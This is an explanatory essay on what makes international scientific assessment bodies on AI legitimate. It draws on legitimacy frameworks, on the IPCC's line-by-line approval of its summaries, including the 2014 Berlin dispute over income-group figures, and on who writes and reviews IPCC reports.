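# What makes an international scientific assessment body on AI legitimate worldwide

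## What a scientific assessment body does and what legitimacy means

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, written by appointed experts to inform policy. The experts judge how strong the evidence is and where it conflicts, then report to governments, most of which lack the staff to review the research themselves. Climate science has had an international assessment body since 1988. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two, both less than four years old, and it is still unclear whether rich and poor states, scientists and the public will all accept their reports.

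A team that tests whether a chatbot helps novices plan a cyberattack is doing research. Experts who gather fifty such tests, compare the methods and report how far the results agree are doing an assessment. Expert advisers tell a government what to do, while regulators set rules and enforce them. The UN has tried both advice and assessment for AI. Its High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, gave policy advice, including a recommendation to create a scientific panel. The resulting panel has the narrower job of reporting evidence that matters to decisions without recommending which decision to take. In its published answers to common questions, the UN promises that the panel's analysis will be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

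In practice, scientific assessment can easily become advice. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (updated June 2026), says that the international report of that name makes no specific policy recommendations. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) summarised the same report as recommending that those who manage AI risks layer several approaches. Both descriptions are defensible, because the finding that several safeguards together work better than one is also very nearly an instruction to use several.

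### The four bodies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988 and had produced six assessment reports by late 2025, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar role for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Each report comes with a short summary for policymakers that member governments approve line by line.

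The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has done comparable work on nature since 2012. Its assessments take about three years, compared with six to seven for an IPCC cycle (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, 2026).

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Report), which began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley in England. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), states that the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over its content.

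The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI panel) in February 2026. Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Much of the vocabulary for judging scientific assessment bodies comes from researchers at Harvard and elsewhere who studied why decision makers ignore so much good science. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argued that scientists had concentrated on credibility and neglected salience and legitimacy, which users also care about.

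Findings are salient if they bear on decisions that users face and arrive in time. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, so a perfect forecast of the total may not help.

An assessment is credible if experts judge its findings and methods to be scientifically sound. Most other people cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who took part, which organisation backs the work, and whether science or somebody's interests seemed to determine the result.

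In this framework, legitimacy means that the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair. People judge this by who did and did not participate, how the organisers chose the participants, and whether anyone considered their own concerns.

Credibility, salience and legitimacy are all judgments that particular audiences make, so a report can be credible in Washington but suspect in Harare. These judgments also spread, because people more readily trust a source that others already trust. Writers on AI use the three terms loosely. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, for instance, traces the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in choosing experts and setting the scope. Under the Harvard definitions, that involvement mainly serves salience and legitimacy, and it can put credibility at risk.

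The group's central claim is that each of the three attributes has a threshold, and an assessment that falls below any one of these thresholds is likely to fail, however well it does on the other two attributes. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a later article (2003), argues that efforts to apply science are more likely to work when they raise all three at once.

The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large review from the 1990s, shows how protecting an assessment's credibility can make it less relevant to governments. As Cash and Clark (2001) describe in *From science to policy*, its organisers kept it independent of the politics of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty it was meant to serve, and put it through strict peer review. That protected its credibility, but the treaty's member governments had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen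 and largely ignored the answers. Involving the governments earlier might have produced better questions, but it might also have raised suspicion that politics had shaped the science.

An assessment body can avoid this trade-off. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their regions. Recruiting more scientists from these countries can make the process fairer while adding knowledge that the assessment had missed and questions that more governments want answered. Involving different groups at different stages can also help. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups of stakeholders, who helped set the agenda, and then left the analysis to a narrower group of experts.

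Cash and colleagues based this framework on a literature review, workshops with practitioners and comparative case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. The forecasting cases are the closest to the problem a worldwide body faces. In the US-affiliated Pacific islands, a centre worked closely with local water managers and emergency officials, who used its forecasts. In southern Africa, an institute at Columbia University in New York tried to fill part of the same role but struggled because it was foreign and had too few ties to local institutions that could vouch for it. These comparisons are qualitative and mostly regional. Nobody has measured where the thresholds lie, and the researchers write that they have found no formula for the balance.

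### Being accepted and deserving to be

Cash and colleagues treat legitimacy as something that audiences perceive, which leaves open whether the audiences are right. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it really has that right.

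An assessment body can have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. A panel might be widely trusted only because few outsiders have looked at how it picks its members. Another might follow fair procedures and still meet suspicion from governments that had no part in creating it. What governments and scientists say and do is evidence of sociological legitimacy, but judging normative legitimacy also takes an argument about what fairness requires.

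Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which issue rules and penalize countries that break them. An assessment body does not govern anyone, so their account needs adapting. The idea that carries over best is the content-independent reason, which is a reason to follow a rule whatever one thinks of the rule itself. A club member has such a reason after agreeing to the club's rules. Similarly, a government would have reason to take an assessment's findings as a starting point, including the unwelcome ones, because of how the experts reached them. It could still contest a finding with better evidence and choose any policy it liked, but it could not fairly dismiss the findings as another country's science.

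Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate, which implies that a vote of the UN General Assembly is not enough either. Many governments systematically violate their own citizens' rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Even a weak democracy may have no practical choice but to join a powerful institution, in which case its consent is hardly voluntary. Requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. Worldwide democracy cannot provide legitimacy either, because there is no global electorate or common public debate to support it.

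Their own proposal, the Complex Standard, starts from the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive criteria. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. This criterion does little to distinguish one report-writing panel from another. Comparative benefit asks whether a feasible alternative would do the job significantly better, which matters for AI because two international bodies now review overlapping research. Integrity means there is no gross gap between what an institution professes and what it does. A panel that promised regional balance and then let a few universities draft everything would fail on integrity.

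The last part of the standard is that an institution should justify its controversial choices in public, since outsiders usually know less than insiders about how it works. It should also let critics dispute those choices, including whom it answers to. Accountability alone is too weak a test, because an institution can be highly accountable to only some of the people it affects, as the World Bank has long been to its biggest donors. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car, which gives the buyer reason for distrust even if no fault has been found.

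Democratic consent is the awkward element for a body that hopes to be accepted everywhere. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its form of government, and a panel that answered mainly to democracies would look like a Western club to many other states. Buchanan and Keohane concede part of the problem, observing that democracies tend to be richer, so an institution that depends on their consent may neglect the people who are worst off.

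Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, also divides legitimacy by stage, using terms from the study of the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation and from responsiveness to their concerns. Process legitimacy, which Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy, comes from decision-making that is accountable, transparent, efficient and open to outside groups. Output legitimacy comes from results that solve problems. Schmidt takes the input and output terms from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf.

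The stages do not compensate for one another equally. Scholars often assume that good results and strong participation can each offset weakness in the other. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) argues that good procedure cannot substitute for either, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both. If that holds for assessments, careful peer review will not make a report legitimate when it answers questions nobody has, and a dispute over how the drafters handled comments can damage a report whose science is sound.

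### Four questions for any assessment body

These vocabularies overlap, and applying all of them to every assessment body would produce more labels than findings. Most disputes about legitimacy concern four questions.

1. **Who chooses the experts?** Governments and organisations nominate candidates for the IPCC. For the UN AI panel, the Secretary-General proposed a list and the General Assembly appointed the people on it. Whoever makes the selection settles a good deal before anyone has written a word.

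2. **Whose evidence counts?** If only journal articles qualify, an assessment will miss much Indigenous and local knowledge, which communities hold through practice and tradition and often do not publish. With AI there is also the matter of money. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out that industry funds much of the research and tilts it towards commercial uses, at the expense of work on the consequences for society.

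3. **Who can change or block the text?** IPCC member governments can hold up a sentence in a summary; the UN AI panel's findings need no UN approval. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but they thought that its consensus structure had exposed it to governments with an interest in conservative risk estimates. The paper expects similar pressure over AI, given the incentives of the leading developers to play down the risks of their systems. Shielding a body from that pressure without losing the legitimacy of broad participation is, in its view, at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

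4. **Who uses the result?** The Global Biodiversity Assessment had a named audience and still went largely unread by it. Praise from ministers is easy to find and proves little. A law, a negotiating position or a budget that draws on a report is much better evidence.

### Who counts as the Global South

Disputes over the first two questions are often about how many experts or studies come from the Global South. The term usually covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Japan, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand, though some sources define it differently. It is a rough guide to who has been missing from international science.

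The category "Global South" is even rougher for AI, because it groups China, home to several leading AI developers, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both rich states, with Burkina Faso. The geographical definition, taken literally, also includes South Korea and Israel. IISD's list of the UN AI panel members' countries includes Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Israel, as well as Senegal, Uganda and Pakistan. A panel could therefore fill half its seats from the Global South, defined this way, without including anyone from a country that has little computing power and buys nearly all its AI from abroad.

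## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, which is a government's last chance to change a finding it dislikes. A volume of an IPCC assessment can run to 2,000 pages, but the summary is about 30, and few people outside the field read much else.

The IPCC (2013) distinguishes approval from acceptance in its procedures. Governments approve only the summary line by line. They do not edit the chapters of the full volume, and to accept it they need only agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject.

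### From draft to approved text

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Governments first agree an outline for each group's report. The group's bureau then picks the authors, partly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments both review the second.

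Scientists draft the summary late in this process. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, draws on interviews and observation to describe how the co-chairs, the scientists who lead a working group, assemble a drafting team. They usually take two authors from each chapter and look for people who can explain findings clearly to delegates. Governments comment on the team's draft in writing, and the team then has about two weeks to revise it. Co-chairs think carefully about when to release the new version, because delegates who get it early have time to prepare detailed objections, while those who get it late complain that they have had no time to read it. It often arrives a day or even an hour before the session opens.

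The session lasts about five days. Broome (2014) describes the procedure in *A philosopher at the IPCC*. A sentence appears on a screen, the chair asks for comments, and delegates propose amendments. The scientists who wrote the underlying report say whether it supports each amendment. If it does and no delegation objects, the chair brings down a gavel, the sentence turns green, and everyone moves on to the next one.

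A sentence therefore needs the agreement of both the authors and the governments. The authors can reject wording that their chapters do not support, but they cannot keep a finding that governments refuse to approve, even if the chapters support it. This makes the procedure much better at stopping governments from adding false statements than at stopping them from removing true ones.

When the full meeting gets stuck, the chair sends the dispute to a contact group, a smaller meeting of authors and interested delegations, usually co-chaired by one developed and one developing country. Quicker talks, known as huddles, take place at the side of the hall or in a corridor. Delegates ask what a term means and what it might imply for their negotiating position, and the authors then redraft the text and bring it back. The full meeting must still approve whatever the group agrees, and a delegation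 that was absent from the group can reopen the argument there. Saudi Arabia did this in Madrid in 1995, which infuriated one lead author. Small delegations sometimes have to miss a group because several meet at once.

Under principles that governments agreed in 1991, they must make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, a country can have its differing view recorded. In Madrid, Saudi Arabia eventually withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The threat of a footnote is much less effective against a group of countries.

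### Why governments wrote the rule down

The first assessment, in 1990, had no settled procedure. Delegates from 35 countries approved the summary on physical science at a three-day meeting. Authors, environmental groups and representatives of the oil and coal industries also attended and could suggest wording. A later meeting on the synthesis nearly collapsed. It ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates crowded onto the podium shouting at each other. They rejected the draft by the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, and pieced together a text from the physical science summary and the less contentious conclusions of the other two groups.

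Governments added "final line-by-line approval" to the IPCC's procedures in 1993, together with a review of the draft summary by experts and governments. As Hughes explains, the review let governments comment on the main findings and prepare for the approval session. Line-by-line approval gave them a text that they had all agreed on and could use in negotiating a response to climate change, so they cared a great deal about its wording.

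### Berlin, April 2014

The best-documented dispute over a summary took place in Berlin in April 2014, when 107 governments met to approve the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation. They were also negotiating a new climate agreement, due in Paris the following year. The existing agreement, the Kyoto Protocol, set emission cuts for a list of developed countries, known as Annex I, and none for developing countries. Perhaps the most contentious issue in the climate negotiations was whether to keep that division.

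The draft summary sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. The charts showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply in the previous decade. The Kyoto division had placed China and Brazil with the world's poorest countries. The income groups separated the two from those countries, and a negotiator could use the charts to argue that fast-growing economies should now accept commitments too.

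Governments had already shown in their written comments what they wanted. The IPCC removed most country names before publishing the comments, so Hughes sorted the comments by how closely they matched known negotiating positions. In those that matched richer countries' positions, governments called labels such as "developing" too broad to be useful and asked for more on present and future emissions. In one comment, a government complained that the draft left out the role of Asian coal. In another, a government disputed a statement about developed countries' responsibility, arguing that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010.

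Comments that matched poorer countries' positions asked for longer time spans, emissions per person and explicit mention of historical responsibility. In a comment that carried its name, China objected that the draft stressed the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term trends. Another comment asked to delete a remark that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate the fast-growing emissions of developing countries. The two sides mostly argued over which accurate numbers to show.

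A contact group spent three days on the income categories. IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the arguments. The IPCC authors said that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups kept similar countries together. Opponents replied that the World Bank had not designed its categories for climate policy, that classifying countries by income at a single date biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". They suggested regions, human development or the Annex I division instead. The authors answered that these alternatives would hide the low-income countries, whose emissions had stayed low. On the last day they offered a version that confined the word "income" to a footnote in that section, but several countries rejected it too.

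When governments could not agree, Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, proposed removing the figures. Governments deleted three figures and part of a fourth. These showed emissions by region and by income group, and compared emissions counted where goods are made with emissions counted where people consume them. Two paragraphs of text and part of a third were then deleted. The authors themselves proposed this cut, because the only wording governments might have approved used phrases like "some other countries", from which readers would have learned nothing.

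Some of the governments that insisted on deleting the comparison of production and consumption emissions gave up evidence that helped their own case. Counting emissions by consumption generally shifts them from exporters such as China to the richer countries that buy their goods.

The authors then asked for a reference to where readers could find the missing figures in the full report. Saudi Arabia, China, India and others opposed any such reference. The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection to the deletion, and Brazil proposed adding a note to the chapters themselves saying that income groups were not necessarily relevant to policy. Neither proposal succeeded. Eventually governments deleted two references to chapters that used the income categories.

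Governments cut the section on international cooperation the same night. A contact group began work at about 11 p.m. with two hours to find acceptable text, and the full meeting approved the result at around 3 a.m. One surviving sentence says that the Kyoto Protocol "offers lessons" on participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness, without specifying the lessons.

Most of the summary fared better. Several developing countries wanted to remove the statement that holding greenhouse gases to a level likely to keep warming below 2°C would mean cutting global emissions by 40–70% by 2050, but it stayed in. The draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to fossil fuel combustion. After a long argument, this became about 78% for 1970–2010, with industrial processes included, and a similar share for 2000–2010. The draft also stated plainly that emissions rose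 faster in that decade than in any of the previous three. The approved version refers to "larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period", which is accurate but much harder to understand.

The full report and its longer Technical Summary kept the income figures and the discussion of international cooperation. Governments accepted both documents, although Saudi Arabia and several others recorded their "substantial disagreement" with the use of income groups. In July some of the authors published the deleted figures in *Science*.

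### Stavins and Broome

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote to the co-chairs a few days after the session. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014), he estimated that the section had lost almost 75% of its text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Many of the delegates in the contact group were negotiators in the climate talks, so the IPCC had asked them to approve an assessment of research on agreements they were negotiating. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blamed the structure of the process, which let one or two countries remove a sentence, rather than any one bloc, since delegates from rich and poor countries had behaved in much the same way.

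John Broome, an Oxford moral philosopher, was a lead author on the same volume. His contact group spent three and a half days on a single page about ethics and related matters, which grew to three. A delegate warned the authors that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. The authors replied that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could say what they liked to the press. The section survived, though Broome thought it "mauled" and complained that delegates had made the summary vaguer in many places. The loss of the income figures was worse, and Broome called it censorship because nobody had found a scientific error in them.

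Broome also conceded that the summary contains nothing the authors did not approve. The co-chairs relied on the same point when they answered Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They wrote that the final text remained scientifically credible because the authors had agreed to it, and that the cuts had not affected the chapters.

That answers the charge that governments falsified the science, but Stavins had not made that charge. Authors who must choose between a thin section and no section will usually take the thin one, and their agreement shows only that what remains is correct. The IPCC is open about governments negotiating its summaries, but once the references were gone too, readers of the Berlin summary could not tell that a major finding was missing. This fits badly with Buchanan and Keohane's integrity criterion, under which an institution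 should do what it professes to do.

Broome thought the authors might have saved the figures by jointly threatening to withdraw their names. But by then it was 4:30 in the morning, and they were scattered around the hall, some not fully awake.

### What usually happens to a summary

People remember Berlin because it went badly, so it is a poor guide to the average session. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) covers all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, published in 2007 and 2013–14. For each summary, it compares the word count of the draft that governments reviewed in writing with that of the final version, excluding figures and tables.

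Every summary grew between draft and final version, by 17% to 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27%, despite the cuts made to it.

Mach and colleagues also measured particular passages from the fifth assessment, most of them politically sensitive:

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final | Change |
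|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature increase | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Decadal variability and the apparent "hiatus" in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (impacts summary) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (synthesis report) | 156 | 0 | deleted |
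| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |

Their figure for international cooperation is lower than Stavins's because they started from an earlier draft. Governments expanded one of the two boxes on the treaty's objective and deleted the other, although both dealt with the same politically charged subject in the same assessment. Mach and colleagues suggest that the chairing and mood of a session matter as well as the topic.

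For each summary, they also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the eight summaries. It reached 0.33 for the Berlin summary and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, and accounts of both sessions describe unusually bitter disagreement. Most sessions do not break down, but heavy cutting seems to happen when one does.

Researchers assigned each of the 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts up to two purposes. The summary's authors had made 598 of these revisions before the session in response to written comments, most often to improve clarity and scientific rigour. The 288 changes made during the session were more often meant to increase policy relevance or add examples. Relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes in the session, compared with 6% beforehand, while clarity fell from 20% to 13%. The delegates' main contribution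 was therefore to tie the findings more closely to decisions.

Approval did not consistently make the summaries easier or harder to read. On a simple measure based on word and sentence length, four became easier to read and four harder. Most became more cohesive, with clearer connections between ideas. Nearly all contained more abstract wording than comparable professionally edited reports.

These results are reassuring but limited, because a longer sentence can make a weaker claim. Hughes found that in the 2022 session on mitigation, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions. The word restricts a statement to emissions that nobody captures, so each insertion would have lengthened the text and narrowed the claim. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

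The analysis of purposes covers only one summary, and one of the researchers, Christopher Field, co-chaired the working group that produced it. The researchers knew why the authors had made each change, which outsiders would not, but they were judging their own work. Counting words also cannot reveal a finding that the authors left out of the first draft because they expected a dispute over it.

### The case for and against approval

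The main argument for approval is that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed word by word. After Berlin, Navroz Dubash and other IPCC authors defended the procedure in *Science* on this ground. Howard (2014) reported in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* that they believed approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports. Taking part would then give a government something close to the content-independent reason that Buchanan and Keohane look for.

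However, approving a report commits governments only weakly. Saudi Arabia and its allies recorded their disagreement with the Berlin report on the day they accepted it, and in 2018 four governments refused to welcome another IPCC report at the climate talks.

A second argument is fairness. Researchers in the United States, Germany and Britain made up about a third of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. For a country with few authors of its own, the approval session may be the only real chance to challenge how the drafts frame the problem. Hughes points to Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago, which together made 6% of the recorded interventions when governments approved the sixth assessment's three main summaries. They often supported the authors, and pressed for attention to the 1.5°C limit and to losses that countries cannot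 adapt to. In Berlin, too, developing countries secured language on equity and poverty that was missing from the draft.

In the income dispute, the developing countries that objected were in the high- and middle-income groups, according to IISD. Saint Lucia and Madagascar joined Britain, the United States, the European Union and others in expressing concern about the deletion, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. The poorest countries lost figures that would have shown how little they emit. A veto is most useful to governments that can send enough delegates to cover several overnight meetings at once, and many poor countries send only one.

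Critics of approval argue that consensus makes findings vague or removes them. David Victor, who co-published the deleted material, told Howard that governments with the power to approve a summary will use it to keep out anything "politically inconvenient". Victor preferred a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats. Dubash and colleagues instead wanted the two groups to talk more and to start earlier.

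Victor doubted that earlier discussion would have helped, and said that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the coming fight over country data. The comments that Hughes collected suggest otherwise, at least for the final draft. Governments had also argued about how to categorise countries years earlier, when they approved the report's outline. So the authors had some warning, but the session still ended in deadlock. Although the warning counts against Victor's claim about the comments, the deadlock supports his doubt about earlier discussion, which does not help much when two groups of governments want incompatible things from the same chart.

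The evidence so far suggests that most findings survive approval, including some that governments care about intensely, and that they end up longer and with more explanation. The damage is concentrated in findings that bear directly on which countries should do what in a current negotiation. A few governments can remove such a finding even when it is well supported, and the authors can do little about it. It is harder to say whether the gain in acceptance is worth that loss, because the IPCC has never issued a comparable summary without approval, so nobody can observe how governments would have treated one.

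### Attempts at reform

The IPCC had adjusted the procedure before Berlin. After a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, the IPCC (2011) wrote into its rules a round of written government comments on the final draft of each summary. Members also agreed that contact groups should start promptly, but left this to the chairs. One member suggested that governments also approve the press release, but the others judged that unworkable.

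After Berlin, Stavins proposed that the IPCC stop asking governments for unanimous approval of text on international cooperation, and that it direct public attention to the Technical Summary and the chapters' own summaries. Charles Kolstad, another author, wanted the public to see a clearer distinction between what the scientists wrote and what governments approved, but thought it a mistake to push policymakers away. Edenhofer and a colleague suggested that future reports set out different perspectives on policy questions and examine how past policies had worked. Mach and colleagues more modestly advised bringing in professional editors and cutting jargon.

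IPCC authors and government users of the reports continued the discussion at a workshop in Berlin. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, Stavins and the leaders of two other sponsoring organisations then wrote a memo recommending changes. Stavins and Edenhofer, who had been on opposite sides of the 2014 correspondence, both signed a later paper on the subject, *Reforming the IPCC's Assessment of Climate Change Economics* (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016).

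Line-by-line approval survived all of this. Governments used it for the sixth assessment, and when the pandemic forced the working groups online, they kept the procedure and allowed two weeks for each session. The changes Hughes describes are in how chairs prepare. Before the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which was widely expected to be contentious, the IPCC secretariat arranged training with former chairs, and some co-chairs have held informal meetings to hear delegates' concerns in advance. A skilled chair can make deadlock less likely, but one determined government can still block a sentence.

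## Who writes and reviews IPCC reports

Scientists spend years writing an IPCC report, and governments then argue over its summary for a week or two. A country with scientists on the author teams may still have little say in the text, and even influential authors can only assess research that exists and that they can read. Membership (who is on the teams) is therefore different from voice (who shapes the text) and evidence (whose research the report cites). The IPCC has made far more progress on membership than on voice or evidence.

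### How the IPCC chooses authors

Coordinating lead authors, usually two to a chapter, run the writing team. Lead authors draft the sections, and review editors check that the team deals properly with reviewers' comments. The IPCC pays none of them for their time. The team can also ask outside contributing authors, who do not attend the meetings, for text or data.

Most candidates apply through their national focal point, often an office in the environment ministry or the weather service, which forwards some applications to the IPCC. Observer organisations, such as the World Meteorological Organization, can also nominate people. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the bureau chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees, or roughly one in six (IPCC, 2025).

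According to the IPCC's guidance for applicants, each bureau member begins by naming first and second preferences for authors. A technical support unit, whose staff assist a working group, turns these into a draft list that balances expertise, region, gender and previous IPCC experience. The bureau comments on the list and signs it off, subject to approval by member governments. Under the IPCC procedures, an author team should include at least one person from a developing country and normally two or more. This minimum is low for a chapter team, which can have up to 16 lead authors.

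Scientists in poorer countries can lose their chance of selection before the bureau sees any applications. Britain's focal point advertises each call on the government website and promises in its guidance, *Contributing to the IPCC*, to nominate any applicant who meets the criteria. One African author of the sixth assessment never heard back from the focal point at home and had to apply through an observer organisation. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, says that in some countries candidates have to be "friendly" to the government. When the IPCC surveyed focal points about the fourth assessment, only half of those replying from developing and transition (mostly former communist) countries had nominated anyone, compared with over 90% from developed countries. The bureau can add people whom nobody nominated, but only if it knows about them.

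Nominated candidates need a CV in English and, in practice, a strong publication record. Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique, points out that African scientists are less likely to have such a record. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst who worked on the sixth assessment's mitigation report, adds that bureau members had published with some of the people they selected. Most authors do the work on top of a full-time job. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the working group on impacts, saw participation drop during the sixth assessment among the authors with the fewest resources.

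### Counting the authors

The share of IPCC authors working in the Global South rose from 11% in 1990 to 38% in the sixth assessment, according to *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Part of the shift came from a fall in the American share, from almost 30% of authors to about 10%. The early figures are rough because the IPCC kept no proper records of its first three author teams.

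*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counted more than 660 authors from 90 countries for the seventh assessment, with 42% at institutions in the Global South. That share has probably risen by more than four percentage points since the sixth assessment, because the 2023 analysis counted Japan as part of the Global South and the 2025 analysis did not.

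Britain has 59 of these authors and the United States 55, followed by Australia, Germany and China with about 30 each. All of Africa has around 70. The United States has this many despite a disrupted nomination process. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from an IPCC planning meeting and ordered federal scientists to stop most of their work for the panel. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who has since retired.

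The 42% figure is based on where authors work. By citizenship, half are from the Global South. Of the 664 authors, about 280 work at Global South institutions and about 330 are Global South citizens. The difference of roughly 50 is a net figure, because scientists move in both directions. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. A Kenyan at a British university counts as Global North by workplace but Global South by citizenship. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work abroad, but any who work in Nepal or Malaysia count as Global South by both measures. Of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions, only five are Saudi citizens, and one works for the oil company Saudi Aramco.

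In its own announcement, the IPCC reported that 51% of authors come from developing and transition countries, but Carbon Brief's main measure puts most of them in the Global North. On the IPCC's measure, the share was 44% in the sixth assessment and, as IISD reported at the time, about 30% in the fifth.

Which figure to use depends on the question. An author's workplace better indicates their access to journals, computing power and paid research time. Citizenship may reflect what a scientist who has moved abroad knows about their home region. Neither shows who nominated the author. Saheb, who has French and Algerian citizenship and works in Paris, first approached the French focal point, which warned that competition would be "extremely tough". On its advice, Algeria nominated her instead, with French support. IPCC records list her country as France and her citizenship as Algerian.

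### Who leads the writing

Head counts give lead authors and coordinating lead authors the same weight, although coordinating lead authors have the most control over a chapter. By Hughes's count, the United States and Britain supplied 45% of the coordinating lead authors for the 2007 report on physical science, compared with 35% of the lead authors and 29% of the review editors. These figures cover only one report, which is old and comes from the working group that has consistently had the lowest share of Global South authors.

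Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the IPCC's summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. All but the Netherlands had a co-chair or another bureau member during that period. Brazil, India and South Africa have become important contributors to the summaries, and all three have held senior IPCC posts. Holding these posts may lead to drafting work, or governments that invest heavily in the IPCC may get both. The IPCC also needs drafters who can explain findings to delegates, which favours confident English speakers.

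Language matters inside the chapter teams too. An IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 participants and received 533 replies, 9% of them from Africa. Only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully. Some authors said they had seen colleagues dismissed because their English was poor or because they came from a developing country. Roberts notes that some cultures consider it inappropriate to dominate a conversation, so authors who wait for an invitation to speak may not get one. *Participant Diversity*, a study of IPCC authorship, states that selection is "not enough" without the resources to attend meetings and a voice once there.

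Some authors think the problem lies in the appointments. One coordinating lead author told the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review that half the lead authors on a fourth-assessment chapter were not competent, and complained of "politically correct appointments". A lead author from a developing country wrote that the team had been welcoming but that its developing-country members, including the writer, were out of their depth. In a later survey, another author argued that universities and laboratories, not the IPCC, should correct the imbalance.

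*Adverse Climate*, an essay based on the experiences of sixth-assessment authors, argues that the existing hierarchy does not simply reflect merit. Its accounts come mainly from the working group on impacts and describe barriers facing Global South authors, people of colour and non-native English speakers, among others. Neither these personal accounts nor the complaints about incompetence can show how common such problems are. However, the usual test of merit is a publication record, which also depends on money, libraries and fluent English, so a bureau that relies on it will tend to underrate capable researchers who lack these resources.

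### Who reviews the drafts and stays to the end

Countries with few authors can also influence the reports through written reviews, but many governments do not take part. In an IPCC survey of focal points, 12.5% of respondents from developed countries said their governments had reviewed none of the products of the third and fourth assessments. Only 19 developing and transition countries replied, and six of them (31.6%) said the same. Hughes suspects that the true share is higher, and it seems likely that a focal point too busy to review a report would also ignore a survey.

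The countries that comment most on IPCC drafts tend to be those that supplied most of the authors. Of the ten countries that sent the most comments on the first draft of the 2007 physical science summary, nine, including China and Japan, had together supplied 78% of its authors. Delegates whose governments skipped the review can make general remarks at the approval session but have little to say on technical points.

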